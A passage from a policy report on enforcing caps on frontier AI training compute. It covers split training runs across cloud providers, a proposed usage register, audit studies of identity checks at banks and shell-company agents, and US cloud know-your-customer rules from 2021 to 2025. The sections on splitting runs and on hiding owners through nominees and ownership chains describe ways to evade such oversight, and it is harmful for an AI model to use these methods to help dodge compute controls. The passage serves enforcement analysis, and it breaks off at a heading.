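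The smallest of these runs would need only two sites, but the largest would need more than 4,700. Those sites would hold about 75,000 H100s in total, over twice as many as a single site would need to do the same run in 90 days. Each small site also has too little memory for a large model, so the developer would have to train a small model for longer than is efficient or divide each copy of a large one between sites. Rahman estimates that the result would be only as good as an efficient run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

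Rahman's estimates for training runs of 10^26 FLOP are also uncertain, because they rely on experiments with at most 16 groups and models of up to 16 billion parameters. The conclusion for 10^24 FLOP is much more certain, since a run of that size needs only two groups and about twice the computing used to train Covenant-72B.

### Who could split a run, and who would be caught

Leading domestic developers already rent from several companies; OpenAI rents from three. If the law let each provider supply up to 8,000 H100s to any customer, a developer could rent that many from each of four providers under its own name, without any provider breaking the law. It would then have nearly enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. Splitting the run would reduce efficiency only slightly. In the test with 10 billion parameters and four groups, offsetting the 0.3% increase in loss would take about 6% more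 computing.

Hiding a split run is much harder than exploiting a badly written rule. A well-known developer would have to arrange dozens of contracts, conceal hundreds of millions of dollars in payments and keep its engineers quiet for months. Rahman argues that a split run needs more staff than a run at one site, and that any staff member might report it. The developer would also have difficulty placing many small orders in the tight market of late 2026.

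Cost would probably deter a developer less than the risk of exposure and the penalties that would follow. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers, but a binding cap would take that option away. Rahman notes that the extra cost is unattractive today but might become acceptable to a developer that regulators were holding back. OpenAI has a computing budget of about $50 billion for 2026 and could easily afford an extra $300 million for a split run.

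*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. On present evidence, this objection is too strong for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. No published training run over the internet has used even 1/200 of that compute, and splitting a run that large into dozens of blocks would leave many contracts and witnesses. The objection is much stronger for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a patient developer could reach it with a few dozen chips at two sites, and cloud companies can't investigate every customer of that size.

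### Adding up use across providers

The simplest remedy is for every provider to report its larger customers to one government office, which would add up each customer's use. In Egan and Heim's alternative, providers would compare their customer lists by private set intersection. That might work for a handful of hyperscalers, but 43 providers working in pairs would have to make 903 comparisons.

The register would need several things to work:

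- The reporting threshold must be far below the cap. If providers report only customers with more than 8,000 H100s, the register will contain none of the 43 accounts in the example.
- Each report must name the beneficial owner, so that the office can connect accounts under different company names. Resellers have to report their own customers for the same reason.
- Reports must give the type and number of chips and the dates of use. The office can then add up holdings at any moment and calculate the most FLOP that a customer could have used over time.
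- Companies that own their chips must report their own use. Otherwise a developer could do half of a run in its own data center and rent the rest.
- Foreign providers must take part, or the developer must report its use abroad.

The workload seems manageable at a threshold of 760 H100s. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so no more than about 26,000 accounts could have exceeded that threshold at once. The real number would be much smaller, since a few companies hold most of the chips. But world capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the maximum could be more than 80,000 by the end of 2026. At a threshold of 80 H100s, the maximum would already have been 250,000 at the end of 2025.

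To enforce a cap on holdings, the office could compare each owner's total with the limit. To enforce a cap on total FLOP, it would also need to know which accounts were working on the same model. OpenAI's use of three providers doesn't show that it splits a single run across them. The developer would have to declare each large run and list its sites, and the office could check the declaration against the providers' records.

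A law can also treat linked sites as one cluster. US law already has a clause on linked data centers, but a definition based on fast connections would miss low-communication training. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for clusters with links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Google's run across four regions used links at least 60 times slower. To cover such runs, the law would need to count sites together whenever they help train the same model, regardless of who owns them or how they are connected.

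Providers can't easily establish that connection themselves. They can see how much data leaves a customer's machines, but encryption hides the content, and updates small enough for a household internet connection don't stand out. For this reason, Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic largely ineffective. A rule on linked sites would therefore depend on developers declaring their sites honestly, backed by penalties and other ways of finding undeclared sites.

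Rahman recommends a registry of AI chips, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and financial investigations. The registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. If providers added the current customer for each large rental, the registry could also serve as the register of use. Whistleblower rewards could begin without new hardware. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. By May 2026 the Senate had passed a bill to create a similar scheme for chip export violations, and Rahman would extend that scheme to unauthorized training runs.

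Rahman expects chip tracking and whistleblower rewards to work better against private developers than against states, whose employees are harder for a foreign program to reach. This is an advantage for a domestic cap, because the largest American developers have many employees who are subject to US law. A register could also cover most of these developers' rented computing with reports from a few providers.

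## Field tests of identity checks in banking and company formation

A register that adds up a developer's computing use across providers works only if each provider reports the customer's real owner. For decades, banks have had to identify their customers' real owners under standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the body Egan and Heim took as a model for cloud rules. Nearly every country has written those standards into law. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms follow them by writing to thousands of firms while posing as customers.

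### Shopping for an untraceable company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account, own property and sign a rental contract. A formation agent will set one up for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, often within days. The FATF standards require authorities to be able to find out who owns it, but they usually can't unless the agent asked for identity documents at the start.

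In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation agents in 182 countries around 2010 and 2011. Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company to reduce tax and legal liability. The consultant stressed confidentiality and asked about the price and the documents required. The researchers assigned the versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, he worked on government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan. In the terrorism version, he came from a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions cited the FATF rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for secrecy.

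To comply fully, an agent had to ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID. In 48% of the replies, the agent offered a company without asking for a certified copy, and in 22% the agent asked for no documents. The table shows what happened to the emails in the international sample, which left out most American agents.

| Version of the email | Offer, no documents | Offer, weaker documents | Offer, certified ID | Refusal | No reply |
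|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Cites the rule | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offers extra payment | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Under FATF guidance, firms should look harder at riskier customers, but the agents mostly didn't. Findley and colleagues stress that the corruption version made agents less likely to demand certified ID, but most of that drop came from agents who didn't reply. About a third of those who did reply asked for certified ID, whether the customer was the Norwegian or the Uzbek. The possible terrorist had more trouble, but mainly because agents didn't reply, rather than because they asked tougher questions.

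To test whether agents were using silence to politely turn away suspicious customers, the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to those who had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business. About 91% ignored that too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk.

### Rich countries did worse

The researchers also calculated how many agents a customer has to approach, on average, before one offers to set up a company without identity documents. They divided one by the share of emails that got such an offer. The average was about 25 agents in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries. A later paper by the team puts the figure for rich countries at about 10, still far below the figure for tax havens.

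American company formation agents were among the worst at checking identity. About two in five of those who replied asked for no identification, and only ten of the 1,722 agents in a separate US sample met the full standard. This matters for a training cap because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

Several of the havens license and inspect formation agents, which the United States did not, and their better results weren't due to greater wealth or more honest agents. In Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no agent in the study offered to form a company without identity documents. The threat of enforcement also had some effect in the United States, where offers requiring no documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when an email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforced the disclosure rules. Mentioning FATF penalties to agents elsewhere made no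 significant difference. FATF has no inspectors who visit formation agents, whereas every American business has to deal with the IRS.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new laws. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) found that offers that required no documents rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different lists of agents, so the small rise in offers that required no documents may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign of the improvement the new laws were supposed to bring.

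### Fifteen thousand emails to banks

One might expect banks to be more careful than formation agents, because banks have compliance departments and regulators can fine them billions of dollars, while a formation agent may be one person with a website. To test this, the team legally incorporated companies in places with very different reputations, including New Zealand, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands and Papua New Guinea, and set up a trust in Pakistan. They then emailed about 5,000 banks, asking to open accounts for these entities. The information in the emails was true, but the team didn't mention the study.

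*Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), reports 15,563 emails and a reply rate of 22.7%. Banks turned away more customers when the email came from Pakistan or said that the owner would not reveal his identity. The other risk signals had little effect. The stated size of the customer's business ($500,000, $3 million or $30 million over five years) made no significant difference. The 116 scholars whom the team had asked to predict the results expected banks to react much more strongly to risk.

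In the final article, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) are slightly less critical of the banks. They write in their summary that banks distinguished "only marginally", if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers. They suggest that large organizations handle new customers by routine. A clerk with a checklist can ask everyone for a passport, but has more trouble judging which companies deserve more suspicion.

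The experiment measured how banks answered an inquiry, and a bank might ask harder questions before it opened an account. But other evidence suggests that the later checks are weak. In a 2011 review that the draft cites, the British regulator found that more than half of the banks it examined had failed to do the required extra checks on high-risk customers, with some explaining that the customer was "very nice".

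### How an owner stays hidden

About a third of the banks' requests for identity documents didn't specify that the documents had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport would have been enough. A shell company can easily supply one, because formation agents sell the services of nominees, who lend their names as directors or shareholders. One nominee may act for hundreds of companies without knowing what they do or who owns them. *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report by Nielson and Sharman, examines how criminals use such arrangements to hide who controls a company.

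To identify a customer's owner, a provider has to check that a person is who they say they are and that they own the company. The second check is much harder, because ownership can run through several companies in several countries. Suppose a developer owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the cloud customer. The developer's share of the customer is 24%, just below the 25% at which Egan and Heim's scheme would count it as an owner. The provider would then have to show that the developer controls the customer in another way, such as by choosing its managers or paying its bills.

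| Customer | What a basic check finds | What might reveal the real user |
|---|---|---|
| Shell company with a nominee | A registered company and a genuine passport | Share records, and the source of the money |
| Company at the end of a chain | The next company in the chain | Ownership records for every link |
| Subsidiary | A real business, perhaps under another name | The parent's accounts and list of subsidiaries |
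| Reseller | A real business with real owners | The reseller's own customer records |

Subsidiaries are usually easy to trace, since large companies list many of theirs in public filings. But a provider may still undermine a cap by treating two subsidiaries of the same developer as separate customers and never adding up their chips.

Finding a reseller's beneficial owner doesn't show who is using the chips, because the users are the reseller's customers. The register would still need the reseller's customer list. Banks have a similar problem when they handle payments for other banks, whose customers they don't know.

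### The US ownership register

In 2021, Congress tried to deal with American shell companies through the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury Department's financial-crime office. In March 2025, an interim rule exempted every company formed in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, a final rule made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they can leave out American owners. FinCEN also announced it would delete the information Americans had already supplied.

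The exemption depends on where a company was formed, so a foreign developer can avoid reporting by renting chips through a new Delaware company. It would still have to report if it only registered its foreign company in Delaware.

The law firm Butler Snow writes in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that the exemption is "not necessarily" the end of the Act for domestic companies. The exemption is a Treasury rule and the Act remains law, so a later administration could try to restore the duty to report. It would have to collect the deleted information again.

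The later exemption weakens a domestic training cap less than it appears to, because the original law already exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in annual US sales, along with their wholly owned subsidiaries. A leading AI developer could therefore have set up a shell company to rent chips without reporting it. Cloud providers also had no right to search the register. Even before the later exemption, a government that wanted to use ownership records to enforce a cap would have needed a broader law.

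A government that keeps a register of company owners would have to check what companies report. Britain has a public register, but for years it accepted entries without proof. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found one owner listed as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another as Mr XXXXXX.

### Reports, fines and seized money

After a bank accepts a customer, it has to monitor the account and report anything suspicious. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, more than 12,000 a day. A bank can be punished for failing to file a report, but filing an unnecessary one does it little harm, so its staff have good reason to file whenever they are in doubt. Investigators then have to find the useful reports among the rest.

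Findley and colleagues quote FATF's president as saying in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers take "a basic tick-box approach". In 2019, the organization's executive secretary spoke of "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks.

In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that complying with it costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so the percentage rests on a guess, but even if it were ten times too low, the share would still be under 1%. Counting recovered money also leaves out crimes that the rules deter and cases that bank records help to solve.

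A cap on frontier training runs would have to work far better than banks' identity checks. Banks may make crime more expensive even if they stop only a small share of criminal payments, but if five developers were able to exceed a cap and one did so unnoticed, the cap would have failed.

Large fines haven't kept banks attentive. TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offenses in October 2024 and agreed to pay US authorities about $3 billion. According to prosecutors, its automated systems failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. One launderer, who gave employees gift cards, moved more than $470 million through the bank. The penalty came more than six years after the start of that period. A developer can finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days, and fining its cloud provider afterward would not remove the model.

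Enforcement can also shift business from small firms to large ones. Agca, Slutzky and Zeume find in *The Weight of Compliance* that stricter enforcement in the United States raised costs most for small banks. In the counties most exposed to money laundering, small banks shrank while large ones grew. If the same happened to cloud companies, regulators would have fewer companies to watch, but more of the market would belong to hyperscalers that invest in AI developers or build frontier models themselves.

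### How far cloud computing resembles banking

The comparison depends heavily on the threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only a few hundred chips and costs about $2 million. Thousands of legitimate businesses could place such an order, and a shell company with a nominee director could pass for one of them. The experiments resemble this situation, and they give little reason to expect ordinary identity checks to find a developer that wanted to hide.

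A 10^26 FLOP run costs about a hundred times as much, and only a few developers can afford one. Neither experiment included such a customer. Banks ignored a customer's size, but the largest business in the emails to them had revenue of about $6 million a year, so we can't infer how a cloud company would treat a customer worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

A cloud provider also has a commercial reason to investigate such a customer. Unlike a bank accepting a deposit, a provider that buys chips or builds a data center for one customer can lose a lot of money if that customer stops paying. It will therefore want to check the customer's accounts, learn who its investors are and perhaps get a guarantee from a parent company. This information often reveals the owner as well. The incentive is weaker when the customer pays in advance, which a well-funded developer using a front company could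 afford to do.

That developer could also split the run into small orders, such as the earlier example's 43 accounts of about 760 H100s each. Each order would cost between $4.5 million and $5.8 million for 90 days, a normal amount for a mid-sized company. Outside the United States, 8.4% of emails to formation agents led to an offer that required no documents. If cloud providers were equally careless, the developer would have to approach about 12 of them to get one anonymous account and about 500 to get all 43. There may not be 500 companies with that many H100s to spare, and every approach gives someone a chance to report the developer.

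This calculation understates the risk in one respect. A developer can use nominees to pass the identity check, so it doesn't need providers that skip it. It can also open several accounts with the same careless provider under different company names. A shell company bought for $1,000 adds almost nothing to the cost of a $5 million order. It is harder to explain why 43 companies with no products, staff or history all want AI chips at the same time. A provider might not notice anything odd about one of them, but an office that received all the reports could compare addresses, directors and payment records, and might recognize the group even without knowing who owned it.

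The number of reports should be much more manageable than in banking. At most about 26,000 accounts could have exceeded a threshold of 760 H100s at the end of 2025, and American financial firms file that many suspicious activity reports in about two days. Providers could report every account above the threshold without judging which ones looked suspicious, so they would have no reason to file defensively. The experiments also support such a fixed rule, since firms seem better at following a routine than at judging risk.

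Identity checks add little when the customer is one of the largest domestic developers. Microsoft already knows who OpenAI is. But such a customer may be too valuable to refuse. CoreWeave depends on two customers for most of its revenue, while the bank experiment included no customer whose departure could have ruined the bank. When company formation agents were offered extra money for secrecy, they demanded certified ID less often, but they were no more likely to offer to proceed without any documents. This is weak evidence either way about how a cloud company would handle a contract worth billions.

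Regulators could test cloud companies the same way. They could set up a few dozen shell companies, have them request clusters just above and just below the reporting threshold, and record which providers ask for the real owner. Some of the test customers should pose as resellers, since a passport check doesn't help in those cases. Findley and colleagues estimate that each formation agent spent three to five minutes answering their email, so a first round would take very little of the providers' time.

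## United States attempts to enlist cloud providers, 2021 to 2025

At the end of 2025, American cloud companies, unlike banks, still had no general duty to identify their customers, although President Trump and President Biden had both told the Commerce Department to require it. The department published a detailed proposal, which drew hundreds of comments, but had not finalized it. It also tried to get reports from AI developers and to limit where the largest cloud companies could put their chips.

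### Renting is not exporting

In October 2008 someone asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the US export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that they did not, because the rules apply to companies that ship or transmit goods, software or technology, and a company that only rents out computing power does neither. BIS concluded that a provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality, and that if a foreign customer sent its results abroad, the provider was not the exporter of those results.

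The opinion included an exception for weapons. Even when a service isn't an export, an American company needs a license if it knows the service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries make missiles. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will do so, but the letter to BIS had explained that providers couldn't see what their customers were running. Because providers also had no duty to ask who their customers were, they would rarely know enough for the exception to apply.

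In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning, in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), to software that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading it. DeButts (2014) counts the opinion as the third in a series on cloud services. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that until November 2026 the export rules therefore didn't stop a data center from giving remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

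### Trump's order against hackers

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed an order that would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) reported that people saw it as a response to the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers infected a company's software to reach its customers, including government agencies. Foreign hackers often rented American servers and had moved to others by the time investigators obtained the legal papers needed to identify them.

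*Executive Order 13984* (2021), which doesn't mention AI, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules under which US cloud companies would verify each foreign customer's identity and keep records of payments, contact details and the internet addresses used to reach the account. The department could also order providers to restrict or refuse service to particular foreigners, or to foreigners in a particular country, if it found a pattern of hacking from American servers. It could not use this power until 180 days after the identity rules were final.

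The deadline passed in July 2021. That September, the department asked for early comments and received 21. It did not publish a proposal until January 2024, two and a half years late.

### Biden's order on AI

By then Biden had given the Commerce Department a second reason to identify cloud customers. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, he directed it to make US cloud companies report any foreigner who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would also have to get such reports from their foreign resellers.

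The department was to decide which models counted. Until it did, a model counted under the order if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that was housed in a single data center, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

The second condition would have let many training runs go unreported. A peak speed of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s, counting 16-bit operations. But a cluster of 32,500 H100s, with only about a third of that speed, can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so a provider could have argued that it had nothing to report. It could have argued the same about a larger run divided among several data centers.

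A separate part of the order applied to American companies, whether they rented their chips or owned them. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to describe their training plans, the security of their finished models and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and computing power.

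This second duty covered Google and Meta in their own data centers. It didn't limit the size of any training run or rely on cloud companies to monitor anyone.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the customer checks from Trump's order with the training reports from Biden's. It would have applied to every American company that rents out computing power, including resellers and small firms. It would have covered virtual machines, bare-metal servers and free trials, as well as services not usually called cloud computing, such as networks that speed up websites. The proposal would not have applied to the foreign subsidiaries of US providers.

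BIS didn't know how many companies this would affect. Its estimates ranged from about 25 to 1,837, but the higher figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell computing power. Its estimates of the yearly cost ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million.

**Identity checks.** A provider would have to find out whether a new customer and all its beneficial owners were American. BIS defined a beneficial owner much as Egan and Heim did. If everyone was American, the rule would require nothing more. For a foreign customer or owner, the provider would collect a name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses, and verify the person's identity before opening the account. Trump's order had also listed national identification numbers, but BIS dropped them as too burdensome.

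Each company could choose how to verify customers, with or without documents, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. It would also need a plan for accounts it couldn't verify, such as restricting, monitoring or closing them. It would keep its records for two years after an account closed or was last used. Every year it would certify to BIS that its program was up to date and report how many foreign accounts remained unverified.

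American resellers would have the same duties as any other provider. A US provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran equivalent checks, and would have to give BIS a copy of the reseller's procedures within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller hadn't fixed its failings, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. But the reseller would keep the customer records, so BIS would not have the full customer list needed for a register of computing use.

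**Training reports.** A provider would report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it. Foreign resellers had 15 days to tell their provider, which had to pass the report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. BIS could then ask for more information, with another 15 days for the answer. The first report would include:

- who the customer and its ultimate owner were
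- the estimated number of operations in the run, and its start and end dates
- the training practices and the type of chip
- how the customer protected its finished models, and any thefts or other serious security incidents in the previous four years

A provider could estimate the number of operations and the dates from its own billing records, but would have to ask about the customer's security. BIS nevertheless thought the average report would take 20 minutes.

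The duty applied only when a provider knew or had reason to believe that the run was taking place. BIS also wanted every provider to describe its tools for detecting large training runs. It didn't say how good those tools had to be, and in 2024 nobody had tested such tools on a commercial cloud at near frontier scale.

BIS gave four examples of reportable deals. In one, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer, partly in the form of computing credits. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, and BIS makes the trainer, not the building's owner, responsible for the report. In a third, a training run starts below the reporting threshold but grows past it. The rule also covered training "for, or on behalf of" a foreigner, so a Chinese developer couldn't avoid a report simply by renting through a new Delaware company.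 That was stricter than the US ownership register, which no longer requires any information from such companies.

BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately rather than put a FLOP threshold in the rule, and to update them as technology changed. This would have helped keep the thresholds from becoming outdated.

### Powers to cut off customers

BIS could have made providers refuse a foreign customer only after finding that the customer, or people in its country, used American servers for cyberattacks. It would first have consulted several other departments and considered the cost to US providers. A restriction would have lasted up to a year unless BIS renewed it. The size of a training run was not a ground for refusal, so a foreign developer with no connection to hacking could have reported a run of 10^27 FLOP and continued training.

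The penalties for providers were much more serious. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a training run using $190 million to $250 million of rented computing, the maximum would be $380 million to $500 million. A deliberate violation could also lead to a criminal fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Penalties that grow with the contract would suit a training cap, because a fixed fine soon becomes small compared with a frontier developer's cloud bill.

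None of the five leading American developers would have gone through the foreign-customer checks unless it had a foreign beneficial owner. Microsoft could have supplied OpenAI with any number of chips without telling BIS. The rule would have given American providers practice in estimating and reporting training runs, but only those of their foreign customers.

### What 522 comments objected to

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Akin Gump reported 522 comments in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) and expected BIS to issue a final rule. Some commenters wanted BIS to drop the disclosure requirements, while others asked for a narrower rule.

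Amazon argued that the rule would harm national security by driving customers to foreign cloud companies or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft, which had endorsed customer checks a year earlier, now wanted BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and keep the most useful ones (Friedman 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft's two positions are compatible, but they suggest that officials could learn little from its support for the general idea about which duties it would accept.

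The most detailed public objections came from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google. Its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) first challenged the rule's legal basis. Both presidents had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. CCIA argued that a provider can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone, so the rule would in practice regulate purely American transactions, which the act doesn't allow. It added that Congress had barred presidents from using the act to restrict the flow of information, and that BIS's rule covered services whose main job is to deliver content.

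CCIA also doubted that the checks would catch anyone. Hackers could use stolen identities, disguise their internet addresses or break into other people's machines, as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had done. It warned that providers would hold a large new collection of personal data that foreign spies might steal, and that other governments might copy the rule and use it to find dissidents and journalists. CCIA preferred the proposed exemption from the identity checks for providers that ran an approved program against abuse, but complained that BIS could withdraw the approval at any time without notice or appeal. The exemption would not have covered the training reports.

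Eleven associations made a joint submission, CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024). They included the US Chamber of Commerce and industry groups from Japan and Germany. The letter warned that collecting so much personal data could upset an agreement on data transfers between the United States and the European Union. It asked BIS to handle the training reports in a separate rule and perhaps limit them to countries of concern. It also made two specific points about those reports:

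- Providers don't readily have information about how customers train models or protect them.
- The Stored Communications Act forbids some cloud companies to disclose customer records without legal process, and BIS hadn't explained how the reports would fit with it.

Groups that speak for users worried about privacy and the burden on ordinary people. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) criticized the proposal's approach to collecting user information. Consumer Choice Center's *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024) pointed out that the checks would affect people who rent a small server to store their own photos and documents. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which opposes unwarranted government access to communications, also filed a comment (CDT, 2024).

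Most of these objections are much stronger against checks on hackers than against checks on AI developers. A hacker may need only one cheap server for a few days, so a rule has to cover millions of small accounts to find him, and a stolen passport may be enough to get around it. Very few customers want 32,500 H100s, so a rule limited to customers that large, like the one Egan and Heim had proposed, would have avoided most of the cost and most of the collection of personal data.

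The joint letter's two points about training reports would still apply to a narrow rule. A legislature could deal with the first by asking providers only for what they can measure and making developers report the rest. It could settle the second by expressly allowing the disclosures.

### Reports from developers and no final rule

In September 2024, BIS proposed a second rule, which covered the other half of Biden's order. It would have required an American company to report every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. A company would also have had to report if it had, or planned to acquire, a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS would then have sent the company questions about training, security and safety tests.

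This proposal is the more useful of the two for a domestic cap. A developer would have had to report a training run wherever it took place, so it could not have avoided the duty by buying its own chips. Cloud companies, as owners, would have had to report their largest clusters. BIS could have compared the two sets of reports to look for large clusters that no developer had mentioned, but it would not have known who was using them, because owners would not have had to list their customers.

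BIS appears never to have made either proposal final. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists one of them as the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, with text collected in March 2025. On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the instructions behind the training reports and the developer reports. The 2021 order remained, so the identity checks kept their legal basis. An order sent to Congress in 2025, printed by the U.S. House of Representatives as *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, still built on the 2021 order.

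### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have used the large cloud companies in a different way. The rule would have limited how many advanced AI chips American companies could send to each country, but allowed approved data center operators to exceed those limits if they accepted quotas of their own. Commentators usually describe it as dividing the world into three tiers.

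| Destination | Ordinary buyers | Approved operators |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | No limit | No separate limit |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the US | Up to 7% of a "universal" operator's chips in any one country, or up to 320,000 chips over two years for a "national" operator |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China | Licenses normally refused | Not available |

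Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license outside the embargoed countries and didn't count toward the national limit. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost five years on 1,700 chips and about two months on a whole country's 50,000.

Universal status was for companies, mainly the hyperscalers, based in the United States or certain allied countries. An approved company could build data centers in most of the world with a single authorization. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists these quotas in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

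These quotas would have made the hyperscalers partly responsible for where American chips ended up. A company would have had to track its worldwide total and stop building in a country once 7% of that total was there, even if customers there wanted more. Microsoft owned about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 7% of that, or 245,000, is more than enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days. The rule was meant to keep most frontier computing in the United States and allied countries, not to prevent any particular run.

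The quotas set a minimum for the United States, so they would have encouraged hyperscalers to build more there. Even so, they were the closest the US government came to making cloud companies obey a numerical limit on computing power. BIS chose a limit that a company can check by counting its own chips, without knowing who rents them or how they are used. A domestic cap on holdings could use a similar count, but it would also require the customer's name, because it would limit the developer rather than the provider.

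The rule also required licenses to export certain models trained with 10^26 operations or more if their developers had kept the parameters private. BIS thus sought to control trained models as well as chips, whereas earlier proposals for cloud companies had mostly ignored the models.

### May 2025: the rule goes, guidance arrives

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it was dropping the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports BIS's reasons, which were that the rule burdened companies, held back American innovation and damaged relations with countries placed in a second tier. The rule remained law for another year and a half. According to Wiley, BIS had only said that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

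BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. One dealt with companies that help to train AI models for Chinese parties. As Cassidy Levy Kent explain, it warned that a company may need a license in three situations, if it knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence:

- It exports advanced chips to a foreign cloud company that will use them to train a model for a customer with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country.
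- It has already supplied the chips, and their use or user changes to such training.
- It is American and supports such training through a contract, service or job.

BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such work even if they had not broken any rules. A foreign cloud company could therefore lose access to American chips because of a customer it accepted.

This guidance extended the exception in the 2009 opinion. BIS still didn't treat renting computing power as an export. It reminded companies that knowingly helping with certain military work can require a license, and now named AI training as an example. Another document listed warning signs of chip smuggling, such as a buyer that is vague about its parent company, and suggested checks before a sale. A careful provider would probably ask more questions after reading these documents. But a provider with no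 reason for suspicion still didn't have to find out who its customers were, and the warning about military work didn't cover ordinary commercial models, however large.

### Why no duty took hold

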